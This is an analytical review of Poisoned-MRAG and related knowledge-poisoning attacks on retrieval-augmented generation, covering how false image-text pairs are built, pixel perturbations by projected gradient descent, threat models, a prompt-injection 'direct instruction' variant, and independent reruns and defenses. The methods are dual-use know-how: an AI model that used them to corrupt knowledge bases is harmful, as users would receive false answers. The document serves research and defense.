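# Poisoned-MRAG: knowledge poisoning attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation

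## Multimodal retrieval and the text-only attack PoisonedRAG

Poisoned-MRAG is a knowledge poisoning attack on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI model consults a database of images and texts before answering a question about a picture. The attacker adds a few crafted image-text pairs to the database so that the model gives a false answer, chosen in advance, to one particular question about one particular image. Liu, Yuan and colleagues described the attack in the preprint *Poisoned-MRAG* (8 March 2025). Their best success rate was 98%, with five pairs added to a database of 481,782.

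The paper has seven authors, including Yinuo Liu, Zenghui Yuan and Neil Zhenqiang Gong. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), which is about another attack on the same kind of system, cites it under a different title, "MRAG-Corrupter". Its reference list gives the same seven names and the year 2026, but no month, journal or conference.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

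A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date and has gaps in specialist fields, which the model sometimes fills by making things up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model information retrieved from an external knowledge base. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides a text-only RAG system into three components: a knowledge base of texts, a retriever that searches it, and the language model that writes the answer. For each question, the retriever selects the k most relevant texts, and the system gives them to the model along with the question.

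The retriever judges relevance by arithmetic. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns each text into an embedding: a long list of numbers that one can treat as a direction in space. Training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. (Some systems skip the division and use the plain dot product, as Zou and colleagues did by default.) The retriever scores every entry against the question, sorts the scores and returns the top k. This number is small. It was five in the main PoisonedRAG experiments and three in those on Poisoned-MRAG.

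An attacker can exploit the retrieval score because it measures how closely an entry resembles the question, regardless of whether the entry is true. Since only the k highest-scoring entries reach the model, a false entry needs only to score higher than the k-th best true one. A large knowledge base therefore offers much less protection than one might expect.

### When the query and the entries both contain an image

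Suppose a user photographs a bird and asks where the species breeds. A search using only the question could match thousands of entries about birds, because only the photograph shows which species the user means. The multimodal RAG systems that Poisoned-MRAG attacks therefore take an image and a question as the query. They search a knowledge base of image-text pairs, and a vision-language model (VLM), which processes both images and text, writes the answer.

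The retriever now has to compare pairs with pairs. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, a paper on defenses, set out one standard way to do it. The retriever has two encoders in the style of CLIP, a well-known model that learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts in one shared space. One encoder handles the image I and the other the text T. The system adds the two embeddings and rescales the sum to length 1:

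e(I, T) = (img(I) + txt(T)) / ‖img(I) + txt(T)‖.

It then ranks entries by cosine similarity to the query, as before, and adds the top k pairs to the VLM's context along with the query.

A made-up example shows how the sum limits an attacker who controls only the text. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and image embeddings are at right angles to text embeddings. If the system encodes the query the same way as the entries, an entry's score is the average of its image match and its text match. A poisoned entry that repeats the question word for word but has an unrelated picture scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A genuine entry with a good picture of the right bird (0.8) and loosely related text (0.4) scores higher, at 0.6. Real encoders are messier, but the attacker still has to account for the image match as well as the text match.

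Liang and colleagues describe two common multimodal designs in which the query is only text and the entries are only images, not image-text pairs. One writes a caption for each stored image and searches the captions, and the other compares the question with the images directly. The VLM may then never see any text that came with the image. Liang and colleagues point out that Poisoned-MRAG and similar attacks are much less effective against such systems, because these attacks rely mainly on the text to carry the false answer and use the image largely to get the pair retrieved.

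### PoisonedRAG

Poisoned-MRAG builds directly on PoisonedRAG, a text-only attack that Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker chooses some target questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the paper's running example. The attacker then adds N malicious texts per question to the knowledge base. If the knowledge base comes from Wikipedia or the open web, the attacker may be able to do this without breaking into any system, by editing an article or putting up a website. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

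Formally, the attacker looks for the set Γ of added texts that maximizes

(1/M) · Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ],

where D is the clean knowledge base, Q₁ to Q_M are the target questions, Rᵢ is the target answer to Qᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it does not. Put plainly, this is the share of target questions on which the attack works. Nobody in the attacker's position can maximize it directly, since the attacker can see neither D nor the inside of the model. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each malicious text taken separately. The retrieval condition requires the text's embedding to be close enough to the question's that the text lands in the top k. The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when that text alone is its context.

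PoisonedRAG calls both the retrieval and generation conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, because a text outside the top k cannot influence the answer. The generation condition is more of a working rule. A text that leads the model to the attacker's answer when it is the only context should also be more likely to do so alongside other texts, but no theorem guarantees this. The gap matters little in the paper's experiments, because the attacker adds five texts and the retriever returns five, so malicious texts can fill every place and leave no room for truthful ones.

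The two conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question would rank at the top but contain no false claim. Zou and colleagues therefore build each malicious text from two parts, one for each condition. First, a language model writes a passage of about 30 words that presents the target answer as fact. For the OpenAI question, this is an invented news item about Tim Cook changing jobs. They test whether a model given the passage produces the target answer, and generate a new passage if it does not. On average, one to three attempts were enough. They then put a second part in front of the passage to get the whole text retrieved.

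PoisonedRAG makes this front part in one of two ways, depending on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it, and uses the target question itself, on the reasoning that no other text would be more similar to the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, so they start with the question and alter it using an optimization method called HotFlip to raise the similarity score further.

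PoisonedRAG's main result is a 90% success rate with five malicious texts per question in a knowledge base of millions of texts. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). Across eight language models, the black-box version succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions. They counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared as a string in the model's output. When they read the Natural Questions answers themselves, the success rates were mostly somewhat lower, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 in the black-box version.

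The comparisons with cruder attacks are more informative than the headline result, because some of those attacks effectively use only half of the text. The table gives the success rate with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, and the share of the five retrieved texts that were malicious in brackets.

| Text that the attacker adds | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
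| False passage only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Question, then false passage (black-box) | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |
| Optimized front part, then false passage (white-box) | 97% (100%) | 94% (100%) | 90% (94%) |

In the first row, retrieval is perfect but the attack has almost no effect, which clearly demonstrates the generation condition. The front part makes a large difference on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, where the retriever often fails to retrieve the false passage alone, but none on HotpotQA, where it retrieves the passage without the front part.

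In text-only RAG, an attacker who knows nothing about the system does about as well as one who has a copy of the retriever. The white-box texts ranked slightly better, but the success rate stayed level or fell. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip slightly damages the meaning of the text, and that the unaltered question at the start of the black-box texts also helps steer the model towards the false answer. The white-box version took about 26 seconds of computation per text, while pasting in the question took almost none. CorruptRAG, a later attack covered in the literature review of *Architecture Matters* (2026), uses one text per question instead of five.

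### What Poisoned-MRAG keeps, and what its attacker knows

*Poisoned-MRAG* reuses most of this design. Its poisoned pairs must meet the same two conditions: each pair must be more similar to the target query than the genuine entries are, and the VLM must give the target answer when it reads the pair. The text again begins with the text of the query, followed by the false claim, and the attack again inserts five pairs per target query. The retriever in these experiments returns only three entries, so five successful pairs are more than enough to displace every genuine one.

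Unlike PoisonedRAG, Poisoned-MRAG pairs the false text with an image, and both must match the query. The attacker can either reuse the query's own image (the dirty-label variant) or generate an image that fits the false text and alter it slightly so that the retriever returns it (the clean-label variant).

The threat model, or what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, is close to PoisonedRAG's. The attacker knows the target query, including its image, and can add pairs to the knowledge base, but cannot see its existing contents or access the VLM. The two settings differ only in the attacker's access to the retriever, which is none under restricted access and complete knowledge under full access. Full access is plausible because many operators use an encoder that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues defended their white-box setting on the same ground, citing ChatRTX, an Nvidia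 product that uses a public retriever by default.

The paper also uses the term "no-box" for an attacker who can neither look inside a component nor send it test inputs. This fits only the restricted-access case, since an attacker who holds the retriever's parameters has a white-box view of at least that component. Zou and colleagues call roughly the same restricted case "black-box", because their black-box attacker cannot query the retriever either.

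The assumption about the query is the most open to objection. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng et al., ACL 2026) argues that most earlier poisoning work in medical RAG relies on knowing what users will ask, which is unrealistic in deployed systems. This objection seems stronger for images than for text. Thousands of people may type nearly the same question about a company's chief executive, but an attacker preparing a poisoned pair does not have access to a photograph that a user will take later. The assumption is more reasonable when the image is public and many users are likely to submit it, such as a product photo from a shop's website.

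### Three claims to be first

*Poisoned-MRAG* claims to be the first knowledge poisoning attack on multimodal RAG, but two other papers from the same months make much the same claim. Ha, Zhan and colleagues posted *MM-PoisonRAG* slightly earlier, in February 2025, and a preprint version describes it as the first framework of its kind. The abstract of the version published at ACL in July 2026 says only "a framework". *PoisonedEye*, by Chenyang Zhang and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 and claims priority for "VLRAG", its name for RAG with vision-language models. Based on posting dates, *MM-PoisonRAG* has a better claim to being first than *Poisoned-MRAG*.

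The attacks differ mainly in how many queries each poisoned entry targets. Poisoned-MRAG injects five pairs for a single known query. PoisonedEye injects one pair. Liu and colleagues explain in their *DSPrompt* paper that PoisonedEye can move the image's embedding towards the center of a class, so that a query about any member of the class may retrieve the pair. MM-PoisonRAG has a local attack on chosen queries and a global attack that disrupts retrieval across the entire knowledge base by placing a single entry near the average of all queries.

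## How the poisoned image-text pairs are built

### The objective and the two conditions

The attacker wants as many target queries as possible to return their target answers. Write the i-th target query as Qᵢ = (Iᵢ, Tᵢ), an image and a question, and its target answer as Rᵢ. The attacker adds N pairs for each of M target queries, and looks for the set Γ of added pairs that maximizes

(1/M) · Σ 1[ VLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ],

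where D is the clean knowledge base. This is the objective of the text-only attack, with pairs in place of texts and a VLM in place of the language model.

As before, the attacker cannot evaluate this expression, and even with full access it would be hard to maximize. Each term is either 1 or 0, so a pair that almost works counts the same as a hopeless one, and nothing in the score points towards a better pair. *Poisoned-MRAG* therefore replaces the objective with two conditions on each poisoned pair P:

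- Retrieval condition: sim(e(P), e(Qᵢ)) > sim(e(d), e(Qᵢ)) for the genuine entries d in D.
- Generation condition: VLM(Qᵢ, P) = Rᵢ.

Here e is the retriever's embedding of a whole pair and sim is cosine similarity. The attacker still cannot check either condition exactly, because the first depends on D and the second on the hidden VLM. Instead, they make the left side of the first inequality as large as they can and test the second condition on a different VLM they can access.

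### The false text

Both variants of the attack use the same kind of text. The attacker starts with a description that presents the target answer as fact and gives it to the stand-in VLM together with the target query. If the VLM doesn't give the target answer, the attacker refines the description and tries again. Once it does, the attacker paraphrases the description into N versions, one for each poisoned pair, and puts the target query in front of each.

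In the paper's aircraft example, the query is a photo of a Boeing 707 with the question "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" The target answer is Aerovision Industries, an invented company, which the false description names as the developer. An invented company suits an experiment because no genuine entry mentions it and a VLM would be very unlikely to produce the name by accident.

This procedure assumes that the real VLM will respond to the text as the stand-in did, and that the paraphrases work as well as the original. Both assumptions seem reasonable when the text states the answer outright. The greater risk to the attacker is that the real VLM recognizes a famous airliner and answers from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved text.

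### The dirty-label pair

In the dirty-label variant, the attacker attaches the query's own image to the false text. In the example, each poisoned pair consists of the query's photo of the Boeing 707, the question about its developer, and a version of the claim about Aerovision Industries. The term "dirty-label" comes from research on poisoned training data, where a "dirty" label is one that does not fit its image.

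Reusing the query image lets the attacker work without access to the retriever. If the system runs query images and stored images through the same encoder, two identical images get identical embeddings, so their similarity is 1 whatever the encoder's parameters are. No genuine photo of a Boeing 707 can match the query image better. Starting the poisoned text with the question also helps it match the query, although the false description that follows makes that match imperfect.

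A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the image adds. As in the earlier bird example, an entry's score is the average of its image match and text match.

| Entry | Image match | Text match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entry about the Boeing 707 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| False text with a poorly matching picture | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Dirty-label pair | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

With the wrong picture the false text loses to the genuine entry, but with the query's own picture it wins easily.

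Real retrievers are more complicated than this average. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniIR*, described a retriever called CLIP-SF, which forms a weighted sum of the image and text embeddings, with weights that it learns in training. Multiplying two such sums gives four terms:

score = w₁w₃ (query image · entry image) + w₂w₄ (query text · entry text) + w₁w₄ (query image · entry text) + w₂w₃ (query text · entry image).

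The toy average has only the first two terms, weighted equally. The other two terms compare images with text, so a false text that describes an aircraft also scores slightly higher because it matches the aircraft photo. Wei and colleagues also built retrievers that mix image and text inside the network before producing a single embedding. In these retrievers, an identical image no longer contributes a separate perfect match, though it should still help.

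Their benchmark results suggest that poisoned pairs often face weak competition from genuine entries. They tested CLIP-SF on queries from InfoSeek, a collection of questions about pictures. Each query combined an image with a question, and the correct answers were in image-text pairs. CLIP-SF placed a correct entry in the top five for only 44.6% of the queries, though it was searching a mixed pool of 5.6 million entries, which is harder than searching the InfoSeek pairs alone. A poisoned pair must also outscore the wrong entries, but none of those is likely to contain an exact copy of the user's image.

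### The clean-label pair

The weakness of the dirty-label pair is that a moderator who knows aircraft will notice a Boeing beside a text about Aerovision Industries. In the clean-label variant, the attacker has an image generator draw a picture from the false description, so that the picture and text agree. "Clean" means only that the two are consistent, since the claim is still false.

The generated picture solves one problem, but it no longer matches the query image exactly. In the toy calculation, a pair with a text match of 0.8 needs an image match above 0.5 to beat the genuine entry's score of 0.65. If the generated aircraft reached only 0.4, the pair would score 0.60 and rank below the genuine entry.

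The attacker closes this gap by adding a small perturbation δ to the pixels of the generated picture G. With T′ as the false text, including the question at its start, the attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

1 − sim(e(G + δ, T′), e(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

This loss is zero when the embeddings of the poisoned pair and the target query point in the same direction. The loss compares whole pairs, so with a retriever like CLIP-SF, the perturbation can lower it through both terms above that contain the entry's image, which are the image's match with the user's photo and the image's match with the user's question.

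The bound ε (epsilon) is the most that any single color value may change. Digital images usually store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the default bound for the clean-label variant is 32/255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 68 to 132.

The attacker finds δ by projected gradient descent. At each step, they calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss, and change the image slightly in that direction. The projection then trims any change larger than ε. Calculating these directions requires the encoder's parameters, so the clean-label variant, unlike the dirty-label one, needs full access to the retriever.

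For the Boeing 707 query, the result is a generated picture of an aircraft that fits the Aerovision text. The retriever rates it as more similar to the user's photo than a person would. Since Aerovision Industries has never built anything, no real product contradicts the picture. A false claim about a real company's aircraft would give a careful reviewer more to check.

### Are both conditions necessary?

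Taken literally, neither condition is necessary. The retrieval condition is stricter than the attack requires. The retriever returns k entries, so a poisoned pair only has to rank in the top k to reach the VLM, even if several genuine entries rank above it.

The generation condition is not strictly necessary either, because the VLM receives several entries together. One pair could give the aircraft in the photo an invented model name, and another could name Aerovision Industries as that model's developer. The VLM could then combine the two to produce the target answer, even though neither pair would give it alone.

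Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success either. A pair that produces the attacker's answer when the VLM sees it alone may fail when a genuine entry that names Boeing is retrieved with it. The attack avoids much of this problem by adding more pairs (N) than the retriever returns (k), which can crowd out the genuine entries. If k is larger than N, at least k − N of the retrieved entries are genuine, and the outcome depends on whether the VLM's answer follows those or the poisoned ones.

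The conditions still work well as design rules. Yang and colleagues tested weakened versions of M3Att, their own attack on medical systems, first pairing the altered image with the original, truthful text, then pairing the false text with the unaltered image. The models' performance recovered in both cases. In the second, it recovered because the retriever no longer reliably returned the poisoned entries.

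An attacker can also put the false claim in the image instead of the text, as Liang and colleagues did. Across six models, such images produced the attacker's answer in an average of 63.3% of easy cases, and more often in hard cases, where the model initially knew less about the question. Poisoned-MRAG does not use this method, even in its clean-label variant, where the attacker already generates the image.

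### How well would the pairs escape notice?

The text is probably easier to spot than the image. An encyclopedia article about an airliner does not normally open with "Who is the developer of this aircraft?", and "this aircraft" makes little sense outside a conversation about a photo. The same opening would look ordinary on a forum or an FAQ page, but in both variants, all N texts for a target query begin with the same question. The dirty-label pairs also share one image, which makes them an obvious target for duplicate removal.

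*Poisoned-MRAG* argues that human reviewers would struggle to notice the perturbation in the clean-label images. It reports no human study to support this claim, and studies of similar perturbations give reasons to doubt it.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used the same bound of 32 for the opposite reason. They wanted a change large enough for people to notice on a screen but too small to alter what the picture showed. They chose the bound with this aim and did not base it on a measured detection rate.

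In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for bounds up to 8, but was above 2.5 at 16 and 32. A moderator would have a harder task because they would have no original for comparison.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger test without such pairs, in which 330 people saw examples and then judged bird photos one at a time. They recognized more than 80% of the images altered at a bound of 8, a quarter of the clean-label default.

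The best evidence that people often miss an attacker's changes comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). Participants knew that some images were altered, but they identified only 42% of the altered ones at a perturbation bound of 16 and 27.4% at a bound of 8. At 16, they correctly judged 98% of the clean images to be unaltered.

A second test in the same paper indicates how much the attack method affects how noticeable the changes are. Participants looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a bound of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only 30% of those from another. Because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick exactly half, these figures compare the attacks with each other and are not detection rates.

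The bound alone does not show whether people would see the change. None of these studies tested Poisoned-MRAG's own images, and all the participants who judged visibility were looking for alterations, which a busy moderator might not be. Still, the bound of 32 is at least as large as every bound in these tests, and an attentive reviewer would probably notice something wrong with many of the images. The claim that reviewers would struggle to notice the changes is unproven and may be false.

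### Attacking without knowing the query

Both variants start from the exact image and question that a user will submit. Yang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows these. They state that such attacks become much less effective without this knowledge, but they did not measure how much less effective Poisoned-MRAG would be. They compared M3Att only with an adapted text-only attack, because most multimodal attacks cannot run without a known query.

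The dirty-label variant may work even if the user's query differs from the one the attacker expected. Suppose, in the toy calculation, that the user submits a different photo of a Boeing 707 and the image match falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The poisoned pair still scores 0.80, against 0.65 for the genuine entry. If different wording also cut the text match to 0.6, the score would be 0.70. These numbers are invented, but if real scores behave similarly, an attacker might need to know only the subject of the photo and the gist of the question. The clean-label variant seems more sensitive to such differences, because the attacker tunes the perturbation to the embedding of one query.

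M3Att does without a known query altogether. It targets medical systems that retrieve image-text pairs by comparing images alone, so the poisoned text does not have to resemble any question. The attacker does need a sample of images like those in the knowledge base, which Yang and colleagues argue one can obtain by interacting with the system. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters of similar images and averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest each cluster's center. Each average stands in for the unknown queries in that region.
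2. For each cluster, the attacker takes a medical image that is already close to this average and uses projected gradient descent to move it closer, with ε = 16/255.
3. A language model rewrites the accompanying report so that it is misleading but clinically plausible, for example by changing how severe a finding sounds. Yang and colleagues avoid blatant errors because a VLM with medical knowledge may correct them.

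This adds 40 poisoned pairs in total, less than 1% of the knowledge base. On IU-XRay, a set of chest X-rays, with a CLIP retriever, a poisoned pair ranked first for 33% of queries, in the top three for 61%, and in the top five for 76%. In a case study, altering the image raised the share of test queries that retrieved a single poisoned pair from about 0.01% to 5%.

The effect on the answers was smaller. With only the top entry retrieved, M3Att reduced performance by 8.78% on average across five VLMs and several medical tasks. The damage varied widely. With a retriever called SigLIP, GPT-4o's score on yes/no questions about the IU-XRay images fell from 95.9% to 89.1%, while its score on classifying tissue images from a set called MHIST fell from 74.4% to 55.5%. (Both scores are adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero.)

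These results are not directly comparable with Poisoned-MRAG's success rates, because M3Att makes answers worse across many queries, whereas Poisoned-MRAG tries to produce a chosen answer to a chosen query. Yang and colleagues checked the stealth of their texts, but not of their images. Two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 texts for the poisoned ones. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts they found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, was 0.49 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. The second score is lower partly because there were only two texts to find. A reader who found both but wrongly flagged ten others would score only 0.29.

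M3Att also suggests that an attacker may not need the retriever's parameters to alter an image. In one setting, the attacker estimates how to change the image by making small random alterations and observing how the similarity score changes. Retrieval success was comparable to that with full access, and the process took about 4.4 minutes per image. The attacker must still be able to test images on the encoder, which Poisoned-MRAG's restricted-access setting does not allow.

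M3Att is one of several attacks that reach beyond a single query. *PoisonedEye* can target a class of queries, and Ha and colleagues have a global attack. M3Att's method depends on medical images being very similar. Chest X-rays show the same anatomy from a few standard angles, so 40 points can represent much of what users will submit. The photos people might send to a general-purpose assistant are far more varied, so covering them the same way would probably take many more poisoned pairs.

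## Attack experiments by the authors and by others

### The original tests

*Poisoned-MRAG* reports tests of both variants on two public collections of questions about pictures. InfoSeek questions are about facts related to the subject of a photo, such as who developed an aircraft, and its knowledge base has 481,782 image-text pairs. Most OVEN questions are about what the subject is, and its knowledge base has 335,135 pairs. The researchers chose 50 target queries from each collection and added five poisoned pairs per query. The CLIP-SF retriever returned the top three entries, and eight VLMs from 2024 and early 2025 answered the queries. GPT-4o judged the answers.

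The paper uses two success rates. ASR-G is the share of target queries for which the VLM gives the target answer. ASR-R measures retrieval, and its name is a little misleading. It sounds like the share of queries for which a poisoned pair gets through, but it behaves as the average share of the k retrieved places that poisoned pairs occupy:

ASR-R = (1/M) · Σ (number of poisoned pairs in the top k for Qᵢ) / k.

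If poisoned pairs take two of the three places, the query contributes 0.67 to ASR-R, even though the false text has reached the VLM. When k is larger than N, ASR-R cannot exceed N/k. An attack that gets all five of its pairs into the top ten scores 0.5, so a low ASR-R at large k does not necessarily mean that the attack failed at retrieval.

The third measure is accuracy (ACC), the share of queries that the VLM answers correctly. ASR-G and ACC need not add up to 1, because a VLM can also refuse to answer or give some other wrong answer. The table shows the averages.

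| Dataset and variant | ASR-G | ACC without attack | ACC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, dirty-label | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| InfoSeek, clean-label | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| OVEN, dirty-label | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| OVEN, clean-label | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The clean-label variant did eight points worse on each dataset, a difference of four queries in 50. That is a fairly small drop given that the picture matches its text, but the clean-label attacker also needs the retriever's parameters.

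An attack's success rate depends on what counts as giving the target answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a study of text-only RAG, Dahal and Xiong (2026) distinguish answers that merely mention the target from answers that endorse it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defense looks best. For example, a VLM might write that one source names Aerovision Industries but that the aircraft is really a Boeing. A simple string search would count this as a success for the attacker, whereas a judge like GPT-4o can in principle tell the difference. This is less of a worry for the original tests because accuracy fell. If the VLMs had often mentioned the false answer and then given the right one, ACC should have stayed well above 0.02.

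### Was PoisonedRAG a fair baseline?

*Poisoned-MRAG* also compares its attack with earlier ones, including PoisonedRAG, which had succeeded on about 90% of questions or more in its original text-only tests. Here PoisonedRAG reached an ASR-G of only 0.00 and 0.02 on the two datasets. But it produces only text, and the knowledge base stores image-text pairs, so the researchers had to add pictures made with an image generator.

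As in the bird example, an entry whose text closely matches the question can still fail because of the wrong picture. The baseline also closely resembles a clean-label pair without the perturbation, since both combine false text with a generated picture. Its failure therefore suggests that the clean-label variant depends heavily on altering the image, although the two attacks do not use identical text.

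The test seems unfair as a comparison between attackers, because the attacker in this threat model already has the query's image and could attach it with no extra effort. Attaching it is the obvious extension of PoisonedRAG, whose black-box version pastes in the target question, and gives something very like the dirty-label attack. So the baseline shows that a text attack fails with the wrong picture, but not that the false text in *Poisoned-MRAG* is any better than PoisonedRAG's.

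### An independent rerun

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports the fairer comparison. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and seven defenses, mostly for text-only systems. A smaller multimodal test used the same InfoSeek knowledge base and 50 target queries picked at random from 17,593. A VLM generated a wrong answer to each query, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results.

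They ran the dirty-label attack but not the clean-label one. They also adapted several text-only attacks by attaching the query's image to each attack's text. The table gives the success rates for four of the attacks. "Direct instruction" is a prompt injection attack, where the text is an instruction to the model to give the target answer rather than a statement of that answer as fact.

| Attack text, with the query's own image | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
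|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label Poisoned-MRAG | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| CorruptRAG, knowledge-style text | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Direct instruction | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The first row largely confirms the original dirty-label result on the four OpenAI models, and confirms it less well on the other two.

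In the second row, the PoisonedRAG baseline includes the query's image and scores between 0.66 and 0.85, after failing almost completely without it. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the queries and some of the VLMs, but the image is the only likely explanation for a gap that large. The dirty-label text still scores 8 to 15 points higher than PoisonedRAG on the OpenAI models. The two are about level on Gemini, and PoisonedRAG does slightly better on Claude.

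CorruptRAG beats the dirty-label attack on four of the six models and is slightly behind on the other two. It aims to make each poisoned text effective by itself by addressing both the correct answer and the target answer. Its results suggest that *Poisoned-MRAG*'s text is effective but not exceptional, and that copying the image accounts for most of what the dirty-label variant adds. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that images and texts in the knowledge base are so loosely aligned that an attacker can keep the image fixed and treat the rest as a text attack.

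The rerun may also show whether the poisoned text needs to start with the question. Zhang and colleagues describe the dirty-label text as a VLM-written description of the image and don't mention putting the question in front. If they left the question out, the copied image and the description were enough to get the pairs retrieved, and the pairs would be harder to spot without it.

### A failed attack can still ruin the answer

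Claude and Gemini rarely answered correctly under the dirty-label attack, although the lower success rates against them suggest partial resistance. Gemini gave the target answer to 68% of the queries, the correct answer to 4%, and neither to the remaining 28%. For Claude, the figures were 74%, 5% and 21%. None of the six models was right more than 5% of the time.

With direct instructions, the attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 45% of queries, but just 1% of the answers were correct, so more than half were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. The lower success rate doesn't mean users were well protected, since someone who asks about a Boeing 707 could still get a refusal or the name of a third company.

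The multimodal results don't report the unattacked system's accuracy, so we can't tell exactly how much the attack lowered it. Some of these questions are hard, and a VLM that recognizes an aircraft may still fail to recall the fact about it. If poisoned pairs fill the whole context, a model that rejects them can use only what it learned in training.

### A weaker clean-label result

The clean-label variant has less independent support. Liu and colleagues tested it on InfoSeek as a baseline for their defense, DSPrompt. Without the defense, a poisoned pair ranked first for every query, but the attack succeeded on only 60% of them, compared with the original average of 90%. The system's answers also kept 30% fidelity to those it gave without poisoning, so the VLM apparently still answered a fair number of queries correctly.

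The altered images achieved perfect retrieval, so the loss must come from the later step, in which the VLM reads the retrieved entries and answers. A different VLM or less persuasive false text could explain the loss.

Genuine entries might also have been present. The retrieval measure seems to count queries for which at least one poisoned entry appears in the top k. In the same tests, PoisonedEye reaches 88% for the top three with a single injected pair, which would be hard if the measure counted the share of places filled by poisoned entries. A score of 100% is therefore compatible with one poisoned pair and two truthful ones in the top three.

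### Why the number of pairs matters

With N = 5 and k = 3, the retriever in the original tests could give the VLM three versions of one false claim and nothing that contradicted it. The headline success rate of 98% comes from this setting, which is the most favorable for the attacker.

*Poisoned-MRAG* also varies the two numbers. When k exceeds N, clean-label success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls to about 0.30, while dirty-label success stays above 0.80. (The paper's appendix seems to state this condition the wrong way round, as N exceeding k. That would be hard to reconcile with the main tests, where N is larger and the clean-label attack usually works.)

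The difference between the variants is striking, because both give the VLM the same kind of text. The images may explain it. A dirty-label pair contains the user's exact photo, so its text appears to be about the aircraft in the question. A clean-label pair shows a generated aircraft, and the attacker tunes the perturbation to fool the retriever, which need not fool the VLM. The VLM may therefore favor a genuine entry with a real photo of a Boeing 707 when one appears beside the clean-label pair.

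Ha and colleagues saw a related effect in MM-PoisonRAG, where a single poisoned entry was less effective when the retriever also returned a genuine one.

The best measurements of this competition come from text-only RAG. Zhang and colleagues added either 5 or 30 passages supporting the correct answer to each target question from Natural Questions, then repeated the black-box PoisonedRAG attack with k = 5.

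| Correct passages added per question | Attack success | ACC under attack | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The F1 score combines the share of retrieved texts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that are retrieved. When there are five poisoned texts and five texts are retrieved, the two shares are equal, so an F1 of 0.48 means that just under half of the retrieved texts are poisoned. The attack's success rate fell much further than this share, to one question in nine.

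CorruptRAG remained more effective, with success rates of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.20 under the same three conditions. With five added passages, its texts took up a slightly smaller share of the places than PoisonedRAG's but succeeded more than four times as often. So the wording matters most when poisoned and truthful entries compete, a situation that the main *Poisoned-MRAG* tests avoid.

On the original Natural Questions data, most attacks stayed effective when only k was changed, whatever its value. Most questions there had only one correct passage in the top five, so a longer list mainly added irrelevant text. Raising k helps only if the knowledge base has correct entries to fill the extra places. An attacker can also respond by adding more pairs.

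In the experiment with added passages, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the passages and then put the target question at the front of each, as the attacker does. An operator can't do this for every question an attacker might target. The results show how strong competition affects the attack, but they aren't evidence that ordinary large databases are safe.

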